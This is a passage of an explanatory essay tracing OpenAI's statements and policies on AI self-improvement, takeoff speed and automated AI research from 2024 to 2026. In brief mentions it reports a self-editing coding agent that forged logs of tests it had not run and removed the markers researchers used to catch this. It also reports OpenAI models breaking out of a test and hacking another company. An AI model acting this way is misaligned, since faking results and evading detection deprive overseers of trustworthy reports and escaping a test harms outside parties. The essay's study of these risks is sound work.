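The measurement is less precise than it looks. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, announced o3 on 20 December, released a small version of it on 31 January 2025 and released the full model on 16 April. The generation took 14, 20 or 31 weeks, depending on which date one uses for o3, and a fifth of that is about three, four or six weeks. The next generation might also be a bigger or smaller step. Finally, the model must cause the acceleration, and it would be hard to separate its contribution from that of new staff and more chips.

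A May 2026 essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes several of these complaints. It points out that OpenAI never defined "generational improvement" or "several months", and that the company judges for itself whether a model has crossed the line. For GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside evaluator tested. The essay also argues that the fivefold speed-up threshold is far too permissive, and contrasts it with Anthropic's twofold threshold.

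The delay is the more serious problem. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate while confirming that the speed was sustained, compared with six months' worth under a twofold threshold. The total would be higher, because research would speed up before it reached the fivefold mark. If the pace climbed evenly from one to five times the 2024 rate over a year, OpenAI would make another three years' worth of progress during the climb, for a total of more than four years' worth in the 15 months before the rule took effect.

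Waiting has some merit, because two quick releases could be luck, and a company that halted after every burst of progress would soon stop taking its own rule seriously. OpenAI also included the other sign, a superhuman research agent, to catch the danger earlier. But that sign still comes very late, since the developer would already have an AI that does research better than its best scientists. The High threshold comes sooner, but giving every researcher one capable assistant would roughly double the workforce at most, and OpenAI set no threshold between that and a fivefold pace. For self-improvement, the High row also lists only security controls, which stop outsiders from stealing the model but don't slow its use inside the company.

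The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when a model can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person two months. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would estimate the model's ability, and an independent body would judge whether it had met the threshold. Outsiders could check this rule without knowing how fast OpenAI's research was going. However, testing tasks of that length would be slow and expensive, and success at them is only indirect evidence that research has sped up.

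It is also unclear how long a halt would last. OpenAI committed to stop until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, a standard it would write itself, and it expected to update the policy before any of its models became Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee provides oversight. If a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements, provided it said so publicly, judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the rival.

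The Critical threshold also shows a limit of the March argument for learning from each model in time for the next. Suppose OpenAI needs eight weeks of public use to discover how people misuse a new model. At the 2024 pace, its researchers would be 40% of the way to the next generation by then, but at the Critical pace they would be two generations ahead, even if progress were continuous. OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that at such speeds its "current oversight practices" might no longer identify new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI.

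## June 2025: "The Gentle Singularity"

In April 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development if a model made AI research go five times as fast for several months, and not to resume until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 10 June Altman wrote in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started" and that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI was its use to speed up AI research. He expected AI to change almost everything, but gradually enough for people to get used to it.

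Altman uses "singularity" to describe the arrival of superhuman intelligence without the sharp break that other writers have predicted. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is more hopeful, but according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he too imagines an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress.

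"The Gentle Singularity" combines several claims about AI takeoff. Altman writes that the takeoff has started, that AI already helps to build better AI, and that money, data centres and robots will form further self-reinforcing loops. He also writes that living through all this will probably feel "impressive but manageable", though someone could accept everything he wrote about AI and robots and still think "manageable" is badly wrong.

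### What had started

Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. The phrase means that humanity can't turn back, without specifying how fast AI will advance. It suits his argument that the singularity will be gentle, because someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing the event horizon.

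Kahn (2025) explained in *Past the event horizon?* that people in AI use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Altman seems to have used the word this way, since he described 2025 as having only "something close to AGI", and a takeoff that runs from AGI to superintelligence could not have started yet. Dating the takeoff from this earlier point also makes it look longer, and so gentler.

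Altman cited scientists' reports of being two or three times more productive as evidence that AI was already speeding things up. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the economist Robin Hanson asked why, then, their wages had not doubled or tripled. Wages are a weak test of productivity, because they depend on contracts and budgets and can lag behind output by years. Altman's evidence is also weak, because he did not say which scientists he meant or how they had measured their productivity. In addition, a scientist who finishes calculations three times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment.

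The blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, thinks Altman was referring to Codex, an AI agent that writes software, which OpenAI had released on 16 May 2025, less than four weeks before the essay. In prinz's view, Codex was the first step towards fully automating AI research, and most readers mistook Altman's announcement of that step for a general remark about fast progress.

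Much of the supporting evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category of danger in April 2025, and it later set target dates for automated research exactly 18 and 36 months after March 2025, when prinz thinks the project began. However, prinz also quotes Pachocki as saying in September 2025 that an automated researcher had been the goal "for a couple years now", which doesn't fit a start in March. According to prinz, Codex, the tool that had supposedly begun the takeoff, did not convince people inside OpenAI until a much stronger version arrived in August, two months after Altman announced the takeoff.

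Still, this reading makes the best sense of the essay because it gives the takeoff a definite mechanism and explains why Altman called the self-improvement "larval", since a larva is an early stage of something else. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was publishing details of how AI accelerated its research.

In 2025 Kahn found support for Altman outside OpenAI, in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Japanese start-up Sakana AI had built a programming agent that edits its own code. The agent takes a test, reviews its performance logs, makes one change to its code and retakes the test. It stores every version that works, including those that score worse than the versions they came from, so that it can return to an earlier version and try a different change. After 80 rounds its score on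 SWE-Bench, a common programming test, had risen from 20% to 50%.

The improvements still worked when the researchers replaced the agent's AI model with another, so they were improvements to the software around the model, not to the model itself. A loop that produces better models would also need new training runs, which take far more computing power. The experiment also raised some concern about control. The agent sometimes forged logs of tests it had not run. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they were using to detect the forgeries.

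### Money, data centres and robots

Altman also described self-reinforcing loops outside research. In one, the money AI earns pays for data centres that run more AI. He also imagined people building the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then run the mines, lorries and factories that produce more robots, and then build more chip factories and data centres.

If robots could double their own number every year, a million of them would become about a billion in ten years. That is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. But if a research loop lets AI keep improving the designs and the factories, each doubling may take less time than the one before.

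Altman didn't say which loop he expected to matter first. If AI research alone is enough, the takeoff could be largely over before anyone has built a million humanoid robots. If production is also needed, the pace would depend on mines and factories, and people would at least be able to see it happening.

He also expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as data centres become automated. He wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, which is close to an outside estimate of 0.3. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for about 29,000 queries. The cost of electricity limits how far the tenfold yearly price falls he had described in February can go. Once electricity is most of the cost, prices can keep falling only if each query uses less energy or energy gets cheaper.

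### A decade of research in a year, or a month

Altman wrote that if AI made it possible to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", progress would clearly move at a different pace. Research would be ten times as fast in the first case and 120 times as fast in the second.

| Time that passes | Research done at 10 times the old speed | At 120 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 2.3 years |
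| 1 month | 10 months | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2½ years | 30 years |
| 39 months (from the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its entry into force) | 32½ years | 390 years |

"The Gentle Singularity" raised the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month. Ten years before the essay, no program had beaten a professional Go player on equal terms, and nobody had invented the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. At the faster rate, 120 times the old speed, that much research would take a month. Even the slower rate is twice the pace at which OpenAI had promised, two months earlier, to stop development until it had specified safeguards, a promise Altman did not mention.

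Such speeds are hard to reach because the work AI cannot speed up limits the overall gain, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a tenth of research time goes on something AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish, research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. To make research 120 times as fast, AI has to speed up more than 99% of the work. "Or a month" is therefore a much bolder idea than "in a year", though Altman presented both as hypothetical.

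The best argument for calling this takeoff gentle is that research can advance faster than daily life changes. James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, was sympathetic to Altman's thesis for this reason. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he pointed out that important technologies have taken a while to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity.

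This helps less with some of Altman's own examples. Robots that run an entire supply chain do not have to wait for existing companies to reorganise. Criminals and armies may also adopt a dangerous discovery much faster than hospitals adopt a useful one. Altman also thought the world might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonise space the next, which would be fast adoption.

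Slow adoption also gives no extra time for decisions that must be made before adoption. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space as examples. It argues that an explosion of research would force people to settle such questions far faster than their institutions were built for, with no time for "slow trial and error". Altman's optimism depends on trial and error, since he expected people to make plenty of mistakes and then "learn and adapt quickly". That hope is reasonable only if people notice their mistakes before the damage is done.

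Others close to the work were less sure of what was coming. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came to believe that AI research would soon be automated from end to end. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) wrote that this would lead to a future that is almost impossible to forecast. If the future is that hard to forecast, nobody can yet know that it will be manageable.

### "One smooth curve"

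Altman's main argument that takeoff would be gentle concerns the shape of growth. He wrote that an exponential looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point, but "it's one smooth curve". He asked readers to compare how near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years had actually been like.

He is right about exponentials. If the level of AI doubles every *T* years, its level after *t* years is

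*A* = *A*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Five doublings from now the level is 32 times today's, and five doublings ago it was 1/32 of today's. The same will be true from any later point on the curve. But it is also true for every value of *T*:

| Doubling time | Time to reach 32 times today's level |
|---|---|
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | 117 years |
| 1 year | 5 years |
| 1 month | 5 months |

These three would look the same on a graph with no dates on the axis, so a smooth curve doesn't show that people can manage the pace. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Everest, which is also smooth. Whether people can manage depends on how the doubling time compares with the time they need to pass a law, retrain for a new job or discover what is wrong with a model.

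The appeal to 2020 is a better argument because it rests on people's experience of getting used to each new model. But that experience is a guide to the future only if each doubling is about as easy to absorb as the one before. An AI that goes from a quarter of a person's ability to half is still an assistant, but after two more doublings it has twice the ability of the person who is supposed to supervise it.

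Mowshowitz made a similar objection. Altman was surprised that the world had changed so little with superintelligence so close. Mowshowitz answered that the world would look strange only once superintelligence was built, and he called the quiet of 2025 "the calm before the storm". He wrote that people can adapt to a great deal, but not to something that kills them, and that they can't adapt enough to compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are.

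He also doubted that people had got used to AI at all. He thought they had mostly found ways to ignore it, and admitted that he had not worked out everything o3 could do, although he writes about AI for a living. If he is right, those five years were easy partly because people left the technology unused, and the ease will not last as they learn what to do with it.

The bigger difficulty is that the research loop would change the shape of the curve. On an exponential, the doubling time stays the same. Suppose instead that AI does the research, and that AI twice as good makes research go twice as fast. Each doubling then takes half as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes four years, the two cases compare like this:

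| Level of AI | Steady exponential | With the research loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| 2 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| 4 | Year 8 | Year 6 |
| 8 | Year 12 | Year 7 |
| 16 | Year 16 | Year 7½ |
| 32 | Year 20 | Year 7¾ |

The formula for the last column is

*A* = *A*₀ ÷ (1 − *t*/8)

which goes to infinity in year 8. Nothing real can do that, so chips, electricity or ideas would run short first. But the early years are surprisingly uninformative. In year 2 the steady curve is at 1.41 and the other at 1.33, and in year 4 both are at 2. Someone in year 4 who looks back on a smooth, unthreatening past could hardly tell which curve they were on. On one of them AI improves twofold over the next four years, and on the other it improves sixteenfold in less time than that.

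Altman could reply that research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but AI does that research twice as fast, every doubling takes the same time and growth stays exponential. His smooth curve depends on ideas getting harder to find about as fast as AI gets better at finding them. He may believe this, but he did not argue for it, and he wrote that such fast research would make the rate of progress "quite different".

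Because of the title, Kahn placed Altman in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp. But the essay does not specify how long the takeoff will last, and its examples fit a fast one better. In January Altman had said that a fast takeoff was more possible than he used to think, and he did not retract that in June.

### How the 2023 post treated the same ideas

Much of the essay's material was already in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, with other conclusions attached.

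| | February 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI that speeds up research** | "perhaps more impactful than everything else" | Perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI |
| **Shape of progress** | The first AGI is a point on a continuum | One smooth curve |
| **Limits on use** | Society agrees on very wide bounds, and users have much freedom within them | The same |
| **Risks** | OpenAI will act as if they are existential | "Serious challenges", and some things "will go really wrong" |
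| **Pace** | Developers should slow down together at critical junctures | Not mentioned |
| **Outside checks** | Audits, standards for stopping a training run, government insight into large runs | Not mentioned |
| **Prospects** | Progress could hit a wall, and success is "far from guaranteed" | Most of the path is "now lit" |

In 2023, "Planning for AGI and beyond" followed its remarks about AI that accelerates its own progress with a warning that the final stages would go quickly and a call to slow down. In 2025, Altman moved from the same idea to robots and data centres. He also treated steady progress beyond AGI as the reason to expect a manageable transition, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had taken it to mean that the world could become "extremely different" and that the risks could be "extraordinary".

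Altman still warns of some dangers. "Planning for AGI and beyond" had warned of an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. "The Gentle Singularity" says more broadly that superintelligence should not be too concentrated with "any person, company, or country", which would include OpenAI. It also warns that a small misalignment can do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. But it does not suggest that AI could end humanity or escape human control.

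Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but bad at serving their long-term interests. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought this was misleading. He worried more that developers would be unable to give a superintelligence any goal they chose than that they could give it only short-term ones. The safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish also found Altman "wildly optimistic", but he disagreed with Lifland because a developer who can align AI to long-term goals can presumably align it to goals in general. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, observed that a feed already serves the company that runs it, and that everyone knows how to make a better one. If so, the example shows a conflict between a company's interests and its users', which is a much easier problem than an AI that serves no one's interests.

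The omissions do not prove that Altman had come to think extinction less likely. Five months later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* again called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility of slowing the whole field. Pethokoukis read "The Gentle Singularity" as a response to public anxiety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just warned of unemployment as high as 20%, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. A wish to reassure people would explain the softer language even if Altman's expectations had not changed.

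Altman suggested that developers first solve the alignment problem, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI acts on what people collectively want in the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. As worded, this is stricter than the 2023 post, in which OpenAI wrote that safety and capabilities often had to advance together and asked only for safety to advance faster relative to capabilities.

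But Altman put solving alignment before *distributing* superintelligence, and did not say it should come before building it. A company could build superintelligence with alignment unsolved and still be following the plan. He also did not say what should happen if alignment took longer than expected. The most important difference between the two texts is that the 2023 post did answer this, though vaguely, by saying that developers should slow down.

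Mowshowitz summed up the alignment plan as "solve alignment" and complained that Altman did not say how developers should do it. He also thought the two steps contradicted each other, since AI that acts on what everyone collectively wants cannot also do what each user wants. The steps are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because society could set bounds collectively and let users choose freely within them, as OpenAI had proposed in 2023. Someone would still have to set those bounds. In 2023 OpenAI hoped that the world's institutions would agree on them and planned experiments to gather outside opinion, but more than two years later Altman was asking the world to start a conversation about what they should be.

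The journalist Matt Yglesias asked which new policies Altman thought a much richer world could consider. Mowshowitz defended Altman, arguing that anyone who names a painful trade-off before it has to be made will be attacked for it. People can decide how to share the wealth once they have it, he said, if they are still alive and in control.

### The dated forecasts

Pethokoukis doubted the timetable because he saw no evidence for it in economic statistics, business adoption or financial markets. He also quoted Ethan Mollick's remark that Altman and Amodei were making "very bold, very testable predictions". Altman's near-term predictions were agents that do "real cognitive work" in 2025, likely systems that can work out novel insights in 2026, and possibly robots that can do tasks in the real world in 2027.

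The first of these was more an observation than a forecast, because Altman wrote in June 2025 that the agents had already arrived. He gave programming as his example, which is fair given Codex and its competitors.

The second prediction came true in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. The mathematician Paul Erdős found a grid that does slightly better, and in 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could beat it by much, meaning that the number of pairs would grow more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician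 Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, and any fixed positive value, however small, is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The method is better evidence of insight than the result is. Erdős's grid can be described with numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. It used tools that number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter for this problem. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought the proof showed that AI can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* judged it the first AI proof that the field's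 top journal would probably have published if people had produced it alone.

Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten further long-standing problems. On 18 October the company's models finished a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves cannot stay sharply focused for long. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other famous conjectures, including Kakeya's, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). It passed a check in the proof-checking language Lean on 19 October.

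It is sometimes less clear whose insights these are. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It had used roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from them. The dispute is about where one idea came from, and the forecast does not depend on how it is resolved.

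Mathematics is also the field where AI's success is easiest to verify, because a computer can check each step. Altman's forecast was not limited to mathematics, and insights in biology or economics are harder to confirm. Even in mathematics, people still have to interpret the results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups that would make sense of them.

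Altman wrote that robots able to do "tasks in the real world" may arrive in 2027. Factory robots have welded cars for decades, so he presumably meant robots that can cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Brockman said in a 2026 interview that robotics at OpenAI was "still a little bit in the research phase" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Because Altman wrote only "may", a later arrival would not refute his forecast, but it would delay the loop in which robots build robots. AI research would then have to drive the takeoff alone for longer.

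Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* pointed out that Altman named no threshold for the singularity, so no date can settle whether he is right that it has begun. If wonders keep becoming routine, as he predicted, any new ability can count as a further sign of it. His later statements do not follow an obvious order. In July 2026 he said "we are now, like, in the singularity", days after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. In December he said that people were "on the eve of the singularity", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026).

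Tom's Hardware also argued that an intelligence explosion should make a given level of AI performance cheaper, whereas OpenAI's spending on running its models had quadrupled in 2025. But total spending also rises when customers use more AI, and Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance was falling steeply.

Altman's tone had shifted between those two interviews. In July he expected the singularity to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?", and wondered what daily life would be like, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026). He added that he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. In June 2025 he had thought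 that living through the singularity would probably be manageable.

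## October 2025 to September 2026: a dated plan to automate AI research

On 28 October 2025 Altman and Pachocki announced in a livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These goals put dates on the self-improvement that Altman had called "larval" in June. The intern would significantly speed up human researchers, and its successor would run research projects independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Pachocki expected progress to come from more computing power, especially the power models use while reasoning about a problem. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (AI chips) and that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

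When a viewer asked about the arrival of AGI, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting years. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that he would rather build an automated AI researcher and define what that means than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". This is a sensible substitution when discussing takeoff, because its speed depends much more on whether AI can do AI research than on whether it can do other jobs, such as nursing. But "researcher" is also vague, since Pachocki described a system capable of "autonomously delivering on" larger research projects without specifying how large.

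He also thought superintelligence might be less than a decade away, according to ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*. That left up to seven and a half years between the automated researcher and superintelligence. OpenAI had set a date for reaching something close to its Critical threshold, at which it had promised to halt.

### "More like 80%"

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November, OpenAI judged that AI which could beat the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions was "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%".

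By another measure in the same post, AI was only about halfway. OpenAI wrote that in a few years AI had gone from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. Going from three seconds to an hour is a 1,200-fold increase, or about ten doublings. Going from an hour to a six-month research project, which takes about 1,000 working hours, is about ten more.

The same scale gives a rough idea of how fast the plan required AI to improve. Pachocki later described the intern as able to take on tasks of "a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The table is based on assumed task lengths of three working days for the intern and six months for the researcher.

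| | Length of task | Doublings needed | Time allowed | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in November 2025 | 1 hour | | | |
| Intern, September 2026 | 24 hours | 4.6 | 10 months | 2.2 months |
| Researcher, March 2028 | 1,000 hours | 5.4 | 18 months | 3.3 months |

On these assumptions, OpenAI would still have its researcher on time even if progress slowed by a third after the intern arrived. That is odd for a plan based on self-improvement, since the intern should speed up research. Either OpenAI allowed extra time, or it thought that getting AI to work without direction would be harder than the length of the tasks suggests.

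OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. This forecast soon proved too cautious, as one of the company's models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances by May 2026. OpenAI also estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling 40-fold a year, well above Altman's estimate of tenfold in February 2025 and Epoch AI's later estimate of 13-fold.

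The November post was also clearer than the February 2023 post about when a slowdown might come. OpenAI wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down "as we get closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement". According to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, OpenAI's leaders had similarly said on the livestream that they could imagine the whole world wanting to study self-improvement carefully together before it began. If OpenAI kept to its timetable, the decision on whether to slow down would be due by about March 2028.

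### What OpenAI expected by March 2028

Over the next year OpenAI's leaders described the 2028 goal in several ways:

| Date | What OpenAI hoped or expected to have by March 2028 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" that carries out larger projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | A group of AI agents that solves complex problems in fields from mathematics to politics, with people setting the goals |
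| June 2026 | AI that "may" do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision |

The June version, in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), is by far the weakest. Thousands of assistants that all need supervision could meet it by together doing a significant fraction of the research, whereas a system that can run a large project alone is a specific achievement. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous", and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing.

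They still listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, so this was not quite a retreat. The October statement was a target that Altman admitted OpenAI might miss, while the June sentence was a forecast, which they called an "internal belief". Both can hold, because a company can aim for more than it expects to achieve. In September OpenAI again named March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher and reported "strong progress".

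The lasting change was a shift in emphasis from autonomy in October 2025 to human supervision by September 2026. That could mean a less capable system, or the same system with a person in charge of it, and the difference matters for takeoff speed. If people have to approve every step, the research can go no faster than they do. Yet Altman and Pachocki made a bolder forecast about the mechanism in June, when they wrote that AI doing AI research would set the pace of progress "within the next few years".

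### What OpenAI measured

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It published many of those measurements that day in *Research acceleration* (2026), alongside Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), which warns about the dangers.

By mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June the ratio had been below one. Kahn took this to mean that agents produced over three days' worth of research output per human day, but running time doesn't measure output, since an agent may do a day's work in ten minutes or spend a day on a dead end.

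If an hour of an agent's work were worth as much as an hour of a person's, AI would already be doing 76% of the research, and OpenAI would have met its June forecast 19 months early. OpenAI did not claim this. A forecast that AI will do "a significant fraction" of research means little without a definition of what the fraction measures.

Spending also rose. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, went from modest use in January to more than $600 a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. In a blog post also called *Research acceleration*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that most of the median increase came after late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model also cost more to use, part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more work.

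Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown substantially. They asked one another for technical help less often. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because agents now solved many of the problems.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code dominated the output in January. By August every kind of work had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the output.

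This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. Planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it, since deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence while writing a program takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also states directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system, and this statement is more informative than the token counts.

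OpenAI thought agents were "meaningfully accelerating" its research but did not estimate by how much. It warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as the individual measures, because work that agents cannot do takes up more and more of researchers' time and experiments need computing power. The figures show that the loop had become much stronger since 2025, but not how close OpenAI was to the fivefold acceleration in its safety policy.

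### An intern that still needs help

OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Kahn's article mistakenly described those hours as the agents' running time.

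The interventions do not refute the claim, since human interns need help too and the definition allows for direction. But OpenAI had not said in advance how often the intern must succeed or how much help it could have, and AI that sometimes completes a three-day task is a much smaller achievement than AI that does so reliably. The intervention figure also covers only tasks of a day or less, which are shorter than the hardest ones in the definition.

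An intern of this kind that often needs help within a day has a long way to go before it can run a project by itself, as a researcher does. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through any six hours' worth of work without help. It would finish a three-day task alone about 6% of the time. To have a 50% chance of finishing a three-month project of 500 hours alone, it could need help in fewer than 1% of the six-hour stretches. The real gap may be smaller than this suggests, because agents can notice and correct some of their own mistakes, and people sometimes step in only because they have changed their minds.

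Pachocki described a similar experience in March. He said that AI could do experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of programming, but that he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

### "A faster takeoff than I originally thought"

Altman's forecasts were bolder than the research plan. On 19 February 2026 he told the AI Impact Summit in India that OpenAI might be only "a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside. He called this an extraordinary statement and added that "of course we could be wrong".

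In September 2024, Altman had written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which meant March 2030 at the earliest. The new date was about two years sooner. He had already made most of that change by September 2025, when he told the German newspaper Die Welt that in "another couple of years" AI would plausibly make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own. He said that would "start to feel like" superintelligence to him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

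A couple of years from February 2026 is almost exactly March 2028, the date for the automated researcher. It is more likely that Altman saw "early versions" of superintelligence and an automated researcher as much the same thing than that he expected almost no delay between them. His comments to Die Welt suggest this, since making discoveries beyond human reach is roughly the purpose of an automated researcher.

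On the same trip, at an Indian Express interview event called the Express Adda, he predicted "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found "stressful and anxiety-inducing". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, his reason was that the AI used inside OpenAI was speeding up its research. This was firmer than his statement in January 2025, when he said only that a fast takeoff had become more possible. He again gave no length in years, and "originally" could refer to the "very slow takeoff" he predicted in 2023 or to something more recent.

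Pachocki seemed to have the opposite impression. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, he told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" but promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The two views are compatible if Pachocki had expected more than Altman did, or if he was describing recent months and Altman the years ahead.

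On 29 April, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told Altman that he had "arbitrarily decided" that the singularity had started on 1 January and that this was day 119. Altman replied that it felt as though "we are somehow in the takeoff" and that he wouldn't fight the date, according to the transcript of *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026). He accepted January because models had crossed some threshold around the turn of the year, above all in programming. "The Gentle Singularity" had already said that the takeoff was under way 323 days before this conversation.

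He made his remark about being "in the singularity" on the Relentless podcast on 25 July. ABC News explained the term as the point when AI can improve itself. If that means without human help, OpenAI's own figures six weeks later did not support his remark, because people were still choosing the research and had to step in to save many of the longer tasks.

Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, rejected the claim for another reason. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas the models that hacked Hugging Face that month were pursuing a task people had given them. Jackson's test is good for judging loss of control but of little use for judging speed. AI that does exactly what its developers ask could still produce a very fast takeoff if they ask it to build better AI. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity'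 with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) also rejects Altman's claim.

### Fast progress in a slow economy

In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", referring to business. He had expected AI to disrupt companies quickly after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but it had not, because "the economy just has so much inertia" and people keep buying from the same firms, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He did not say which of OpenAI's published forecasts he now thought wrong.

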